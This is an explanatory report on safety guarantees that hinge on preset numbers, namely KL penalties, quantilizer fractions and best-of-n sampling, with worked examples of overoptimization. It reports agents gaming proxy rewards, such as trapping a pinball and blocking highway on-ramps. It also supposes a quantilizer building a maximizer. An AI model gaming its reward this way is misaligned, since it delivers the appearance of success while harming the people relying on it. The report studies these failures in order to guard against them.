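# Safety guarantees that depend on parameters set in advance

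## What it means for a guarantee to depend on a preset number

Several proposals for making AI systems safe limit how hard a system pursues its objective with a single number. When developers train a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), the number is the strength of a penalty on drifting from the original model. A quantilizer picks at random among the better actions of a trusted source, and its number is the fraction of actions that count as "better". For impact penalties, the number is the weight given to side effects. For one family of scoring rules for predictors, it is an exponent that controls how steeply the stakes rise with confidence.

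Each of these rests on an argument that the system will do little harm, or at least do no worse than some known alternative, provided the number is right. The designer picks the number before the system runs, when they mostly can't know the things that determine whether it is right, such as how inaccurately the objective scores rare actions or how often the trusted source itself causes harm.

### Proxy reward, true value and base policy

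Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train the system to raise a score that approximates it, called the proxy reward. An outcome's true value is how good it is by the designers' own standards, and the system cannot observe this directly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as the proxy. The two go together in ordinary driving, but cars trained to maximize average speed block the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while everyone on the ramp waits indefinitely.

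The words "in ordinary driving" matter because Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a score that correlates with true value across the situations that arise under a base policy. A base policy is a trusted way of acting, such as human demonstrations or the model before reinforcement learning. It also provides a natural minimum for true value, because if training leaves the system with less true value than the base policy had, the designers would have done better to skip the training.

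Limiting how far a new policy departs from the base policy requires a measure of departure, usually KL divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀, it is the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)). This is the logarithm of how many times more likely each action has become, averaged over the actions the new policy takes. KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical.

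Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define overoptimization as the regime in which more proxy reward means less true value. The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), where a large fixed reward model stood in for human judges. Its score first rose with roughly the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. That curve isn't universal. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy equal to true value plus a constant is wrong everywhere but harmless, because it ranks every action correctly. More worryingly, a small move away from the base policy can do serious damage if it concentrates probability on an exploit that was already nearby.

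Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that in any finite world where people rate no state as perfect, some proxy differs from their values on only one state and still leads a strong enough optimizer to catastrophe. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0 will lead a strong enough optimizer to crash the trains. The result is part of their case for designs that limit optimization instead of relying on getting the proxy right in training.

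### The common form of the guarantees

Put simply, if some unknown quantity is no larger than a bound, a parameter computed from that bound is guaranteed to keep expected harm below a stated level.

The quantilizer gives the clearest example of such a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) credits it to MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, and Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the guarantee. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, on which the proxy overestimates true value by less than c on average. It discards all but the top fraction f, ranked by proxy reward, and picks at random from the rest. In the worst case, all of the error is in the remaining actions, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f. A designer who will accept a risk of r therefore sets f = c/r. If c = 0.001 and r = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the top tenth.

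The guarantee involves three things that are easy to confuse: a parameter, a fact about the world, and an assumption that connects them. The parameter is the fraction f, which the designer chooses. The fact is the average error of the trusted distribution, which is the same whether or not anybody has measured it. The assumption is that this error is below c and that the system will draw its actions from the distribution on which c holds. The claim "a 10% quantilizer is safe" includes the parameter but leaves out the fact and the assumption.

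Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form for a different penalty, based on chi-squared divergence (a relative of KL divergence that penalizes rare behavior more heavily). The parameter is the penalty weight, which their formula sets to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is the correlation between proxy reward and true value. The designer can measure σ, but r depends on true value, so someone has to estimate it from cases where people have judged the outcome. The square root is about 0.44 at r = 0.9 and about 0.14 at r = 0.99, so estimating r as 0.99 when it is actually 0.9 cuts the penalty to about a third of what the theorem requires.

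### A three-action example

Suppose a system can take one of three actions. An ordinary action has proxy reward 1 and true value 1. A good action has proxy reward 2 and true value 2. An exploit has proxy reward 10 and true value −100. The base policy takes the ordinary action with probability 0.9, the good action with probability 0.09999 and the exploit with probability 0.00001, so its expected true value is about 1.10.

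Now train the system to maximize proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that the best policy under this objective gives each action its base probability times exp(proxy/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Cross and colleagues use the same formula as a model of optimization in general, with 1/β as the optimizing power. Lowering β produces this:

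| β | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.001% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3.5 | 0.013% | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.08% | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 6.5% | 1.80 | −5.3 |

β = 3.5 is close to the best available setting, and it buys very little. Below about 2.3 the system does worse than the base policy. The reason for the collapse is the exponential: relative to the ordinary action, the odds of the exploit go up by a factor of exp(9/β), which is 13 at β = 3.5 and about 8,100 at β = 1.

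If the exploit's proxy reward, which the designer doesn't control, were 20 instead of 10, with its probability and harm unchanged, the true value at β = 3.5 would fall from nearly optimal to about 0.91, which is worse than the base policy. β would have to exceed roughly 7 to improve on the base policy, and the gain would never reach 0.01. If the system were worth running only with a true value of at least 1.11, a band of β around 3.5 would be acceptable when the proxy reward is 10, but no β would be acceptable when it is 20. A parameter's safe range is the band of values at which the system does useful work without unacceptable harm, and that range can be empty.

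The change from 10 to 20 doesn't affect a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction q of the base policy's actions. (*Embedded Agency* calls this fraction f.) Only the ranking of the actions matters, so the exploit could score 2,000 with the same result. At q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of the good action and the exploit in proportions of 9,999 to 1, and the true value is about 1.99. But at q = 0.0001, the exploit makes up a tenth of the top fraction, and the true value is −8.2.

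The two methods are therefore sensitive to different unknowns. The KL penalty's result depends heavily on how high the proxy can score a bad action, while the quantilizer's depends on how often the base policy takes that action and how bad it is. If the exploit becomes a hundred times more common, rising to one action in a thousand, and the good action becomes less common by the same amount, the q = 0.1 quantilizer drops to 0.98, just under the base policy. This change also affects the KL penalty. With the original proxy reward of 10, β = 3.5 now gives about −0.14.

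This example favors quantilizers because good actions make up a tenth of what the base policy does. To reach a good action that the base policy takes only once in a thousand times, q would have to be lowered to about 0.001, and the exploit would then turn up in one draw out of a hundred.

The designer probably could not have spotted the exploit by watching the base policy. Across the base policy's actions, proxy reward and true value have a correlation of about 0.61. But a sample of a thousand actions will miss the exploit 99 times out of 100, and in a sample that misses it the correlation is exactly 1. Putting r = 1 into Laidlaw and colleagues' formula gives a penalty weight of zero. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar but milder example, in which the base generator produces a "hack" 2% of the time. There too the proxy correlates positively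 with quality before optimization, and optimization then shifts probability onto the hack.

### How such a parameter differs from an ordinary training setting

Every machine learning system has settings that somebody picked in advance. One is the learning rate, which sets how large a step the model takes at each update. If it is badly off, training is slow or unstable and the model scores poorly. The engineer is already watching that score, so they notice the problem and try another value.

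In the table, that number is the average proxy reward, and it improves with every reduction of β, including the last one. An engineer who tuned β by proxy reward would go past the safe range. Demski and Garrabrant make this complaint about quantilizers. They write that the acceptable risk r gives the designer "a knob to turn that will seemingly improve performance", while the risk of failure grows. The failure may be sudden because of what they call extremal Goodhart, where optimization pushes a system out of the range in which proxy and goal agree. Under weak optimization, there may be no sign that this range has a limit. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate c or choose r. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the quantilizer's threshold as given and lists the question of when an agent could adapt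 it through experience as an open problem.

The same difficulty arises in control engineering. Safe Bayesian optimization is a method for tuning a controller on real equipment while trying only settings that won't damage it. The safety proof for SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, requires an upper bound on a certain norm of the unknown performance function, which is roughly a measure of how irregular the function can be. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), engineers currently have no way to derive that bound from what they know about their equipment. The implementations known to Fiedler and colleagues instead set the width of the error bars to a constant, usually 2, which voids the guarantee. In their numerical experiments, both the constant and an invalid norm bound led to safety violations.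 *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) concludes that with any fixed bound the algorithm has no formal safety guarantee in practice.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) states that if the bound is very cautious, the algorithm gets stuck because it can't certify any new setting as safe to try. The engineer can't find a better value for the bound by experiment either, since the safety requirement applies from the first trial.

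Fiedler and colleagues instead propose basing safety on two assumed limits, one on how fast performance can change as the settings change and one on measurement noise. Engineers can often judge both from physics or simulation. The width of the error bars then becomes an ordinary setting that anyone can tune without putting the equipment at risk. So whether a number is a safety parameter depends on the design around it, and a redesign can make safety depend on a quantity that people understand better. The new guarantee still fails if performance changes faster than the engineer assumed.

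### Penalties and hard limits

The β in the example sets the penalty for each unit of KL divergence. The system can diverge by any amount if the gain outweighs the penalty, whereas a hard limit would forbid divergence beyond a fixed amount, whatever the gain.

A Lagrange multiplier connects the limit to the fixed penalty. It is a penalty weight that is adjusted during training. The weight starts at zero, rises while the system is over the limit, and falls while the system is under it, though never below zero. If the weight settles, it settles at the value that is just enough to keep the system within the limit. With a fixed penalty, someone guesses that value before training and never revises it.

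In the example, with β = 3.5 and the exploit scoring 10, the trained policy is about 0.0045 nats from the base policy, so a hard limit of 0.0045 nats would have produced the same policy. When the exploit scores 20, the fixed penalty lets the divergence triple to 0.014 nats, and true value falls to 0.91. Under the hard limit, the equivalent β rises to about 4.5 and true value is about 1.06. This loss is smaller, but true value is still below the base policy's 1.10, so the limit that suited the first exploit is too loose for the second.

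Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use limits wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. To enforce a limit, the penalty is adjusted during training, and they say that a badly chosen step size for those adjustments means solving the right problem poorly, while a badly chosen fixed penalty means solving the wrong problem. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When the penalty was adjusted during training, 15 of the 20 step sizes on the same grid did. They also show that for some problems no fixed penalty recovers the right solution. Finally, they argue that limits improve accountability because anyone can check a stated limit, whereas lowering a penalty quietly relaxes the requirement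 and can pass for routine tuning.

They concede that penalties suit preferences people are willing to trade off, that adaptive multipliers can oscillate, and that a system that stays within a limit on its training data may exceed it on new data. The last point seems the most serious for safety, though they note that penalties have the same weakness.

A large enough penalty can sometimes guarantee safety as well as a limit would, but how large it must be often depends on another unknown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI agent that can act or ask, and a human who can trust or oversee. It proves that a finite penalty on violations makes the best policy exactly safe if the penalty exceeds the per-step cost of asking and oversight divided by (1 − γ)η, where γ is the discount on future costs and η is the smallest chance of a violation under any unsafe policy. With a cost of 1 and γ = 0.99,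 the penalty must exceed 1,000 if η is 0.1 and 100,000 if η is 0.001. If unsafe policies can have a chance of violation arbitrarily close to zero, no finite penalty meets this condition.

A hard limit also has to be set at some number. Aouad and colleagues study how large a fixed KL budget should be in RLHF when the proxy is trained on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model, the budget should grow with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget than the model recommends leaves gains unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. A developer who wants a budget in nats can count M but still has to guess p, which they call "a stylized measure" of how well preference data carries over from one prompt to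 another.

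## The quantilizer's fraction

### Definition and guarantee

In a q-quantilizer, the top fraction q is a share of the base policy's probability, not of the number of possible actions. Each action above the cutoff gets its base probability divided by q, each action below it gets zero, and an action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. Suppose the base policy takes a great action 10% of the time, a decent one 30% and a poor one 60%. At q = 0.25, the great action gets 0.1/0.25 = 40%, the decent one gets the remaining 60%, and the poor one gets nothing. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base policy. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the base policy sometimes takes.

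The guarantee given earlier follows because the quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy π₀. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from action a that the proxy leaves out, and let k be its average under π₀. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times c(a). Since each probability is at most π₀(a)/q, the sum is at most k/q. In MIRI's examples, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the base policy, and the expected harm from a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as much.

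Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the most proxy reward for a given limit on harm. Suppose a designer requires expected harm to be at most 1/q times the base policy's, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. A policy that makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does would break this rule, because all of the harm might come from that action. So each action a can have a probability of at most π₀(a)/q. To get the most proxy reward, a policy gives the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a quantilizer.

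These theorems rest on three demanding assumptions: nothing outside the proxy can make an action better than it looks, the system makes only one choice, and it actually draws that choice from the distribution on which k holds. Setting q also requires a number for k.

### Choosing q when k is known

Suppose the base policy's proxy rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top fraction q then has an average proxy reward of 100 − 50q, so the quantilizer's expected true value is at least 100 − 50q − k/q. This lower bound is highest at q = √(k/50). If k = 0.5, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee is 90, compared with 49.5 for imitating the base policy.

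The designer has to pick q before finding out whether k really is 0.5. The table gives the guaranteed true value for three possible values of k.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 5 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 90 | 45 | −405 |
| Best q for that k | 90 (q = 0.1) | 68 (q = 0.32) | 0 (q = 1) |
| Imitation (q = 1) | 49.5 | 45 | 0 |

The quantilizer's guarantee is no better than imitation's if k is ten times the designer's estimate, and far worse if k is a hundred times the estimate.

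As long as q stays below 1, overestimating k by some factor is exactly as bad as underestimating it by the same factor. But q can't go above 1, so a designer who greatly overestimates k ends up with an imitator at worst, while the loss from underestimating k has no such limit. This is a good reason to guess high, though a guess high enough to push q to 1 removes any benefit from quantilizing.

The benefit also depends on how much the base policy's actions differ in proxy reward. If the rewards ranged only from 45 to 55, then with k = 0.5 the best q would be 0.32 and the guarantee would be about 52, barely above imitation. If k were 5 or more, imitation would be the best choice.

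The harm reaches k/q only if all the harmful actions are in the top fraction. If harm were unrelated to proxy reward, it would stay at k for every q. How the harm changes as q shrinks depends on how common very large errors are. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which form occurs.

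*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the effect of shrinking a selected top fraction toward zero, as lowering q does. Selection keeps helping if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection becomes useless and then harmful. A designer who knew that extreme errors were rare enough could use a smaller q than the formula recommends. But a sample from the base policy contains few extreme cases, so it's a poor way to find out how rare extreme errors are.

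### When the proxy also misses benefits

The proof fails if the proxy leaves out good things as well as bad ones. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true value into the proxy reward and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base policy. Taylor's guarantee holds if the hidden part is never positive, but it drops by a further (1 − q)c/q if the hidden part can be as high as some positive number c.

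That can be a big loss. Take k = 0.5 and q = 0.1 again, but let actions be up to 10 points better than the proxy indicates. The guarantee falls from 90 to 0. In the worst case, the bottom nine tenths of the base policy's actions each have a hidden benefit of 10 and the top tenth each have a hidden harm of 95. These still average −0.5 across the base policy, so it looks nearly harmless. The quantilizer keeps only the top tenth, where the hidden harm cancels the average proxy reward of 95. A designer who knew about the 10 points would choose q = 0.46 and get a guarantee of about 64.

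If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, Carey proves that exact imitation is the only policy with any guarantee. MIRI reports Taylor's related result that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. Many business and policy decisions might be like that. People who make them do acceptably on average because large gains offset large losses, but a quantilizer may keep the losses without the gains.

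Carey also considers the reverse case, where the proxy can overrate an action by only a limited amount but can underrate it by any amount. The best guarantee then comes from either maximizing the proxy or imitating the base policy, never from a q in between. In the example, if the proxy overrates actions by at most 20 points, a maximizer is guaranteed at least 80. The designer therefore has to know which way the proxy errs before choosing q.

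### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on altered versions of three standard reinforcement learning tasks. In Mountain Car, the goal was for a car between two hills to reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, the goal was for a simulated robot to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true value was that score minus a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, a known trick for scoring without really playing.

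Reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Carey built the quantilizers by training neural networks to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. There were 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for pinball. The paper's text gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 for the fraction, q, but its chart of results shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

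The quantilizers achieved more true value than the reinforcement learning agents on every task. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger values of q did not. In Mountain Car and pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Of the three tasks, only pinball had a theoretical guarantee, because its hidden part is a penalty and can never be positive.

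Carey gives two reasons why theory and practice might differ. The quantilizers had only a sample of the base policy's behavior, and the trained networks only approximated the top fraction of that sample. A small q makes the limited sample a bigger problem. The top 1% of 380 pinball demonstrations is only about four games, compared with about 38 episodes in Hopper.

These experiments were small and used methods from 2019, which makes them weak evidence about current systems. Carey also tried several values of q on each task instead of calculating one from an estimate of k, so the experiments don't test whether a designer could have chosen a good value in advance.

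### Repeated choices

The bound k/q covers a single choice. If a system makes T choices and the harms add up, the expected total is at most Tk/q. With k = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the expected harm from a thousand choices could reach 5,000 points, against 500 for the base policy. The ratio is still 10, as it is for one choice, but a designer with a fixed limit on total harm has to account for T when choosing q.

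Some harms require a sequence of choices that are each harmless alone. Each choice can become up to 1/q times more likely, so a sequence of T choices can become up to (1/q)^T times more likely. Suppose a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and quantilizes each token at q = 0.5, so that each token can become at most twice as likely. If a particular 40-token piece of malicious code has a one-in-a-trillion chance under the base model, the guarantee allows that chance to grow by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion, so it no longer limits how likely the model is to write the code.

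The designer can avoid this by treating the whole sequence as one action. Quantilizing complete answers at q = 0.5 can at most double the chance of the malicious code. But long sequences then leave little room for improvement at each step. Over 100 steps, a q of 0.01 for the whole sequence can make an outcome at most 100 times as likely. A q of about 0.955 at every step gives the same limit, but discards less than a twentieth of the options at each step.

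Repetition also matters for a quantilizer that can modify itself or build other systems. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing in those cases. MIRI answers that building a maximizer would be bizarre behavior under a sensible base policy, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to do it. If the base policy builds a maximizer in one choice out of a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does so in at most one out of 100,000. This bound is reassuring for a single choice, but over 100,000 choices it allows an average of one maximizer.

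### Setting the cutoff from the share of corrupted states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* replaces k with a quantity that may be easier to estimate, the share of states in which the observed reward is wrong. This report calls that share p because the paper uses q for the number of corrupted states. Rewards run from 0 to 1. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

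The rule for δ assumes that good states are plentiful enough that, for any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of states have a reward of at least δ and so pass the cutoff. In the worst case, all the corrupted states, a fraction p of the total, pass the cutoff but have a true reward of 0. The agent's average true reward is then at least δ(1 − p/(1 − δ)), which is highest at δ = 1 − √p. If 0.1% of states are corrupted, δ is about 0.97, and the agent falls short of the best possible reward by at most about 0.06.

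The guarantee is sensitive to p, much as the quantilizer's guarantee is sensitive to k. If the designer sets δ for a p of 0.1% and the real share of corrupted states is 1%, the shortfall could be as large as 0.34. At about 3.2%, corrupted states could make up everything above the cutoff, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In the paper's own experiment, the cutoff given by the rule did poorly when good states were scarce. An agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles, one of them corrupted, so the rule gave δ = 0.8. With only one good tile on the grid, δ = 0.8 earned an average true reward of 0.05, while δ = 0.5 earned 0.13 and δ = 0.2 earned 0.38. With four good tiles, δ = 0.8 did best, at 0.77. Results varied a lot between runs, but the agent with the calculated cutoff did worst on the grid furthest from the rule's assumption. An ordinary Q-learning agent earned no more than about 0.03 on any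 of the grids, so even a badly set cutoff was an improvement.

### Deriving q from measured error

Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, argues that a limit on harm is a poor basis for choosing q, because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. Gillen would instead calculate q from the accuracy of the proxy, which is a learned probability distribution over how valuable each plan might be. The designer also needs a generalization bound, an upper limit on the proxy's average error on new cases of the same kind as its training data. One way to get this bound is to measure the proxy's error on human-judged cases kept out of training and add a margin for chance.

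The calculation applies the quantilizer's guarantee to prediction error instead of harm. If the average error on ordinary plans is at most B (after adding a constant so that error is never negative), the average error on the plans the system selects is at most B/q. This limits what people's true values could be. The designer evaluates each policy under the least favorable values within that limit, then picks the policy that does best. As the proxy becomes more accurate, the system optimizes harder without anyone adjusting q by hand.

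The resulting policy is often exactly a quantilizer, but if the estimates for the highest-ranked plans are too noisy, it discards those as well. Gillen notes that Taylor had already proved a similar result with a simpler bound, which limits the average distance between proxy and true value. With that bound, the best policy is always a quantilizer.

This is an improvement on picking a fraction that feels safe, but it depends heavily on how good the bound is. In Gillen's example, a theoretical bound puts the error of a handwritten-digit classifier at no more than about 16%, while the estimated true error is 1.8%. Overestimating by a factor of nine is tolerable, since in the example with rewards from 0 to 100 it would triple q from 0.1 to 0.3 and lower the guarantee from 90 to 83.

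Rare disasters seem to me a more serious problem.

Gillen's setup limits true value to between 0 and 1, so no outcome can be vastly worse than an ordinary failure. Suppose instead that a disaster is a loss of a million points on the 0 to 100 scale. For k to be at most 0.5, the probability of a disaster under the base policy must be at most one in two million. To be 95% confident of that, the designer would need about six million judged cases without a disaster.

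One of several objections from readers of Gillen's post was that almost any way of restraining a system, including a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem, so the question is which worst case matters. Gillen agreed but argued that the quantilizer's worst case is the right one and that designers can find its bound "without just guessing a number".

Another reader worried, like Demski and Garrabrant, that people would always be tempted to lower q a little further. Gillen agreed too, and hoped that a q with a theoretical basis would be less tempting to adjust. This is a fairly weak defense, because a company under commercial pressure can recalculate B with more generous assumptions as easily as it can change q.

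A third objection was about planning. A plan can be very unlikely under the base policy even if every step is likely, so a system that builds plans step by step has to track the whole plan's probability. Gillen's method does this by splitting the distribution over whole plans into a series of conditional choices. The reader doubted that exact splits are common, and Gillen hoped that approximate ones would be enough.

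### Best-of-n sampling

LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the quantilizer in the December 2024 version of its topic page *Quantilization* as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The closest relative in practical use is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model (a trained scorer used as the proxy) picks the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that best-of-n sampling needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

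In best-of-n, n corresponds to 1/q. *BOND* (2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-n selects a given answer. It equals the base model's probability of that answer, multiplied by a factor of at most 1 and by a sum of n terms, each at most 1. No answer can therefore become more than n times as likely as it was under the base model, and expected harm is at most nk. If the base model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries, best-of-16 gives one at most 16 times in 100,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the distribution from the answers' ranking by reward, so an exploit with an enormous score is no more likely to be selected than if its score were just high enough to rank first.

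Best-of-n achieves a lower average proxy reward than a true quantilizer with the same limit on harm. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 100, best-of-10 averages 91 and a 0.1-quantilizer averages 95, though both allow a tenfold increase in harm. The best of ten answers falls outside the base model's top tenth about 35% of the time. A developer can get closer to the quantilizer's average by sampling 100 answers and choosing at random among the top ten. This raises the average to about 94.6 and makes no answer more than ten times likelier, but it requires ten times as many samples.

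A limit of nk is only as reliable as the value of k, and larger values of n can do real damage. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that true reward inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, and offers a way to choose n from data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the weakness to reward models that are accurate only on typical answers. It proposes subtracting λ times an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each score. This should help when the estimate is good, but the developer must then set λ as well.

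Some developers train a model to produce best-of-n answers directly, as BOND does, so that it doesn't have to write n answers every time. If they then use the new model as the base policy for another round, the limits multiply. One round of best-of-10 can make an answer at most ten times likelier, but six rounds can make it up to a million times likelier than it was under the original model. To keep the original guarantee, the developer has to measure how far each new model departs from the original.

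*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the quantilizer's ranking during training. It scores each answer by its reward quantile, the share of the base model's answers that it matches or beats. A quantile can't exceed 1, however much the reward model overrates an exploit. If a developer maximizes this score minus a KL penalty of strength β, the exponential formula for the best policy implies that no answer becomes more than 1/(β(1 − e^(−1/β))) times as likely as under the base model. For small β this is almost exactly 1/β, so β = 0.1 gives practically the same limit as q = 0.1. In the three-action example, doubling the exploit's proxy reward ruined a nearly optimal KL penalty, but it would have changed nothing with quantile scores. The limit applies to the ideal policy for this objective, which a trained model only approximates.

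### Quantilizers as optimizers with limited output

*Quantilization* lists a 2021 post arguing that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer with a bounded amount of output. More precisely, a q-quantilizer does about as well as a perfect optimizer that can use only log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant, to specify its strategy. At q = 0.001, log₂(1/q) is about ten bits.

Suppose the base policy generates strategies as random strings of bits. A strategy that takes n bits to specify then turns up about once in 2ⁿ samples, so a quantilizer with q near 1/2ⁿ does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, imagine a fixed, numbered list of random samples from the base policy. A strategy from the top fraction q should appear within roughly the first 1/q entries, so its position can be written in about log₂(1/q) bits. An optimizer with that many bits can therefore specify a strategy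 as good as the quantilizer's.

The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, on the grounds that MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and weren't satisfied with it. Quantilizing does seem equivalent to such a restriction, but whether the conclusion holds depends on the base policy. Almost all random motor commands would leave a robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands needs an extremely small q to do anything useful. With a q that small, it applies so many bits of optimization that it could do almost anything.

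If the base policy imitates people, the quantilizer only chooses among things people might do. A 0.25-quantilizer over human attempts to make coffee by remote control is like an optimizer that picks the best of about four attempts. A quantilizer with 10 bits of optimization picks from about a thousand attempts, few of which are likely to be catastrophic. With 30 bits, it picks from about a billion, so it could choose something that people do only once in a billion tries.

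## What a KL penalty can and cannot guarantee

Unlike a quantilizer, which limits how much more likely any single action can become, a KL penalty limits this increase only on average. A system can therefore make one action enormously more likely, as long as it still takes that action rarely.

### The best policy under the penalty

The formula for the best policy, which the three-action example used, takes only a few lines to derive. Write R(a) for the proxy reward of action a, and define a target

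π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(R/β) under the base policy, which makes the probabilities sum to one. For any policy π, taking the logarithm of π(a)/π*(a) and averaging over the actions π takes gives

KL(π, π*) = KL(π, π₀) − (average R)/β + log Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

average R − β · KL(π, π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

The system maximizes the left side. On the right, β log Z is the same for every π, and the KL divergence is zero when π is π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the one best policy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the same derivation in slightly different notation.

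*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayesian updating, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence and then rescales. Here the base policy is the prior, exp(R/β) measures how well each answer fits the evidence, and π* is the updated distribution. A smaller β makes the evidence stronger. One extra point of proxy reward multiplies an answer's odds by 1.65 at β = 2 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

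On this view, the penalty is useful even when the proxy is perfect. Without it, the best language model would give all its probability to the single highest-scoring text and lose the original model's variety. But Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view currently offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. A statistician usually gets the strength of evidence from a model of how the data arose. In RLHF, β has to represent how far the proxy can be trusted, and the same β applies to every answer, even though the proxy may be accurate on some and badly wrong on others.

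### What staying close guarantees

A policy with finite KL divergence from the base policy never takes an action that the base policy has no chance of taking. The protection is weaker for actions that are merely rare. A policy within one nat of the base policy can raise the probability of an outcome from one in 100 million to nearly 7%, and a policy 18.4 nats away can make that outcome certain. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 is also about one nat from its base policy, but it can raise a probability of one in 100 million to at most 2.7 in 100 million.

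There is also a limit on the proxy's average error. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive it from a standard inequality. If e(a) is the size of the proxy's error on action a, then for any positive number s,

average e under π ≤ [KL(π, π₀) + log(average of exp(s · e) under π₀)] / s.

Suppose an error above t has probability e^(−t) under the base policy, so the base policy's average error is 1. With the best choice of s, the inequality limits the trained policy's average error to about 3.15 when the KL divergence is one nat and 13.6 when it is ten nats.

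This is a guarantee of the same form as the quantilizer's. The designer can measure the KL divergence but doesn't know the average of exp(s · e), which depends overwhelmingly on the largest and rarest errors. If that average is infinite for every s, the inequality sets no limit.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are an example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target M and any positive ε, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε. They prove this first for distributions of numbers and then for language models whose reward depends only on the finished text.

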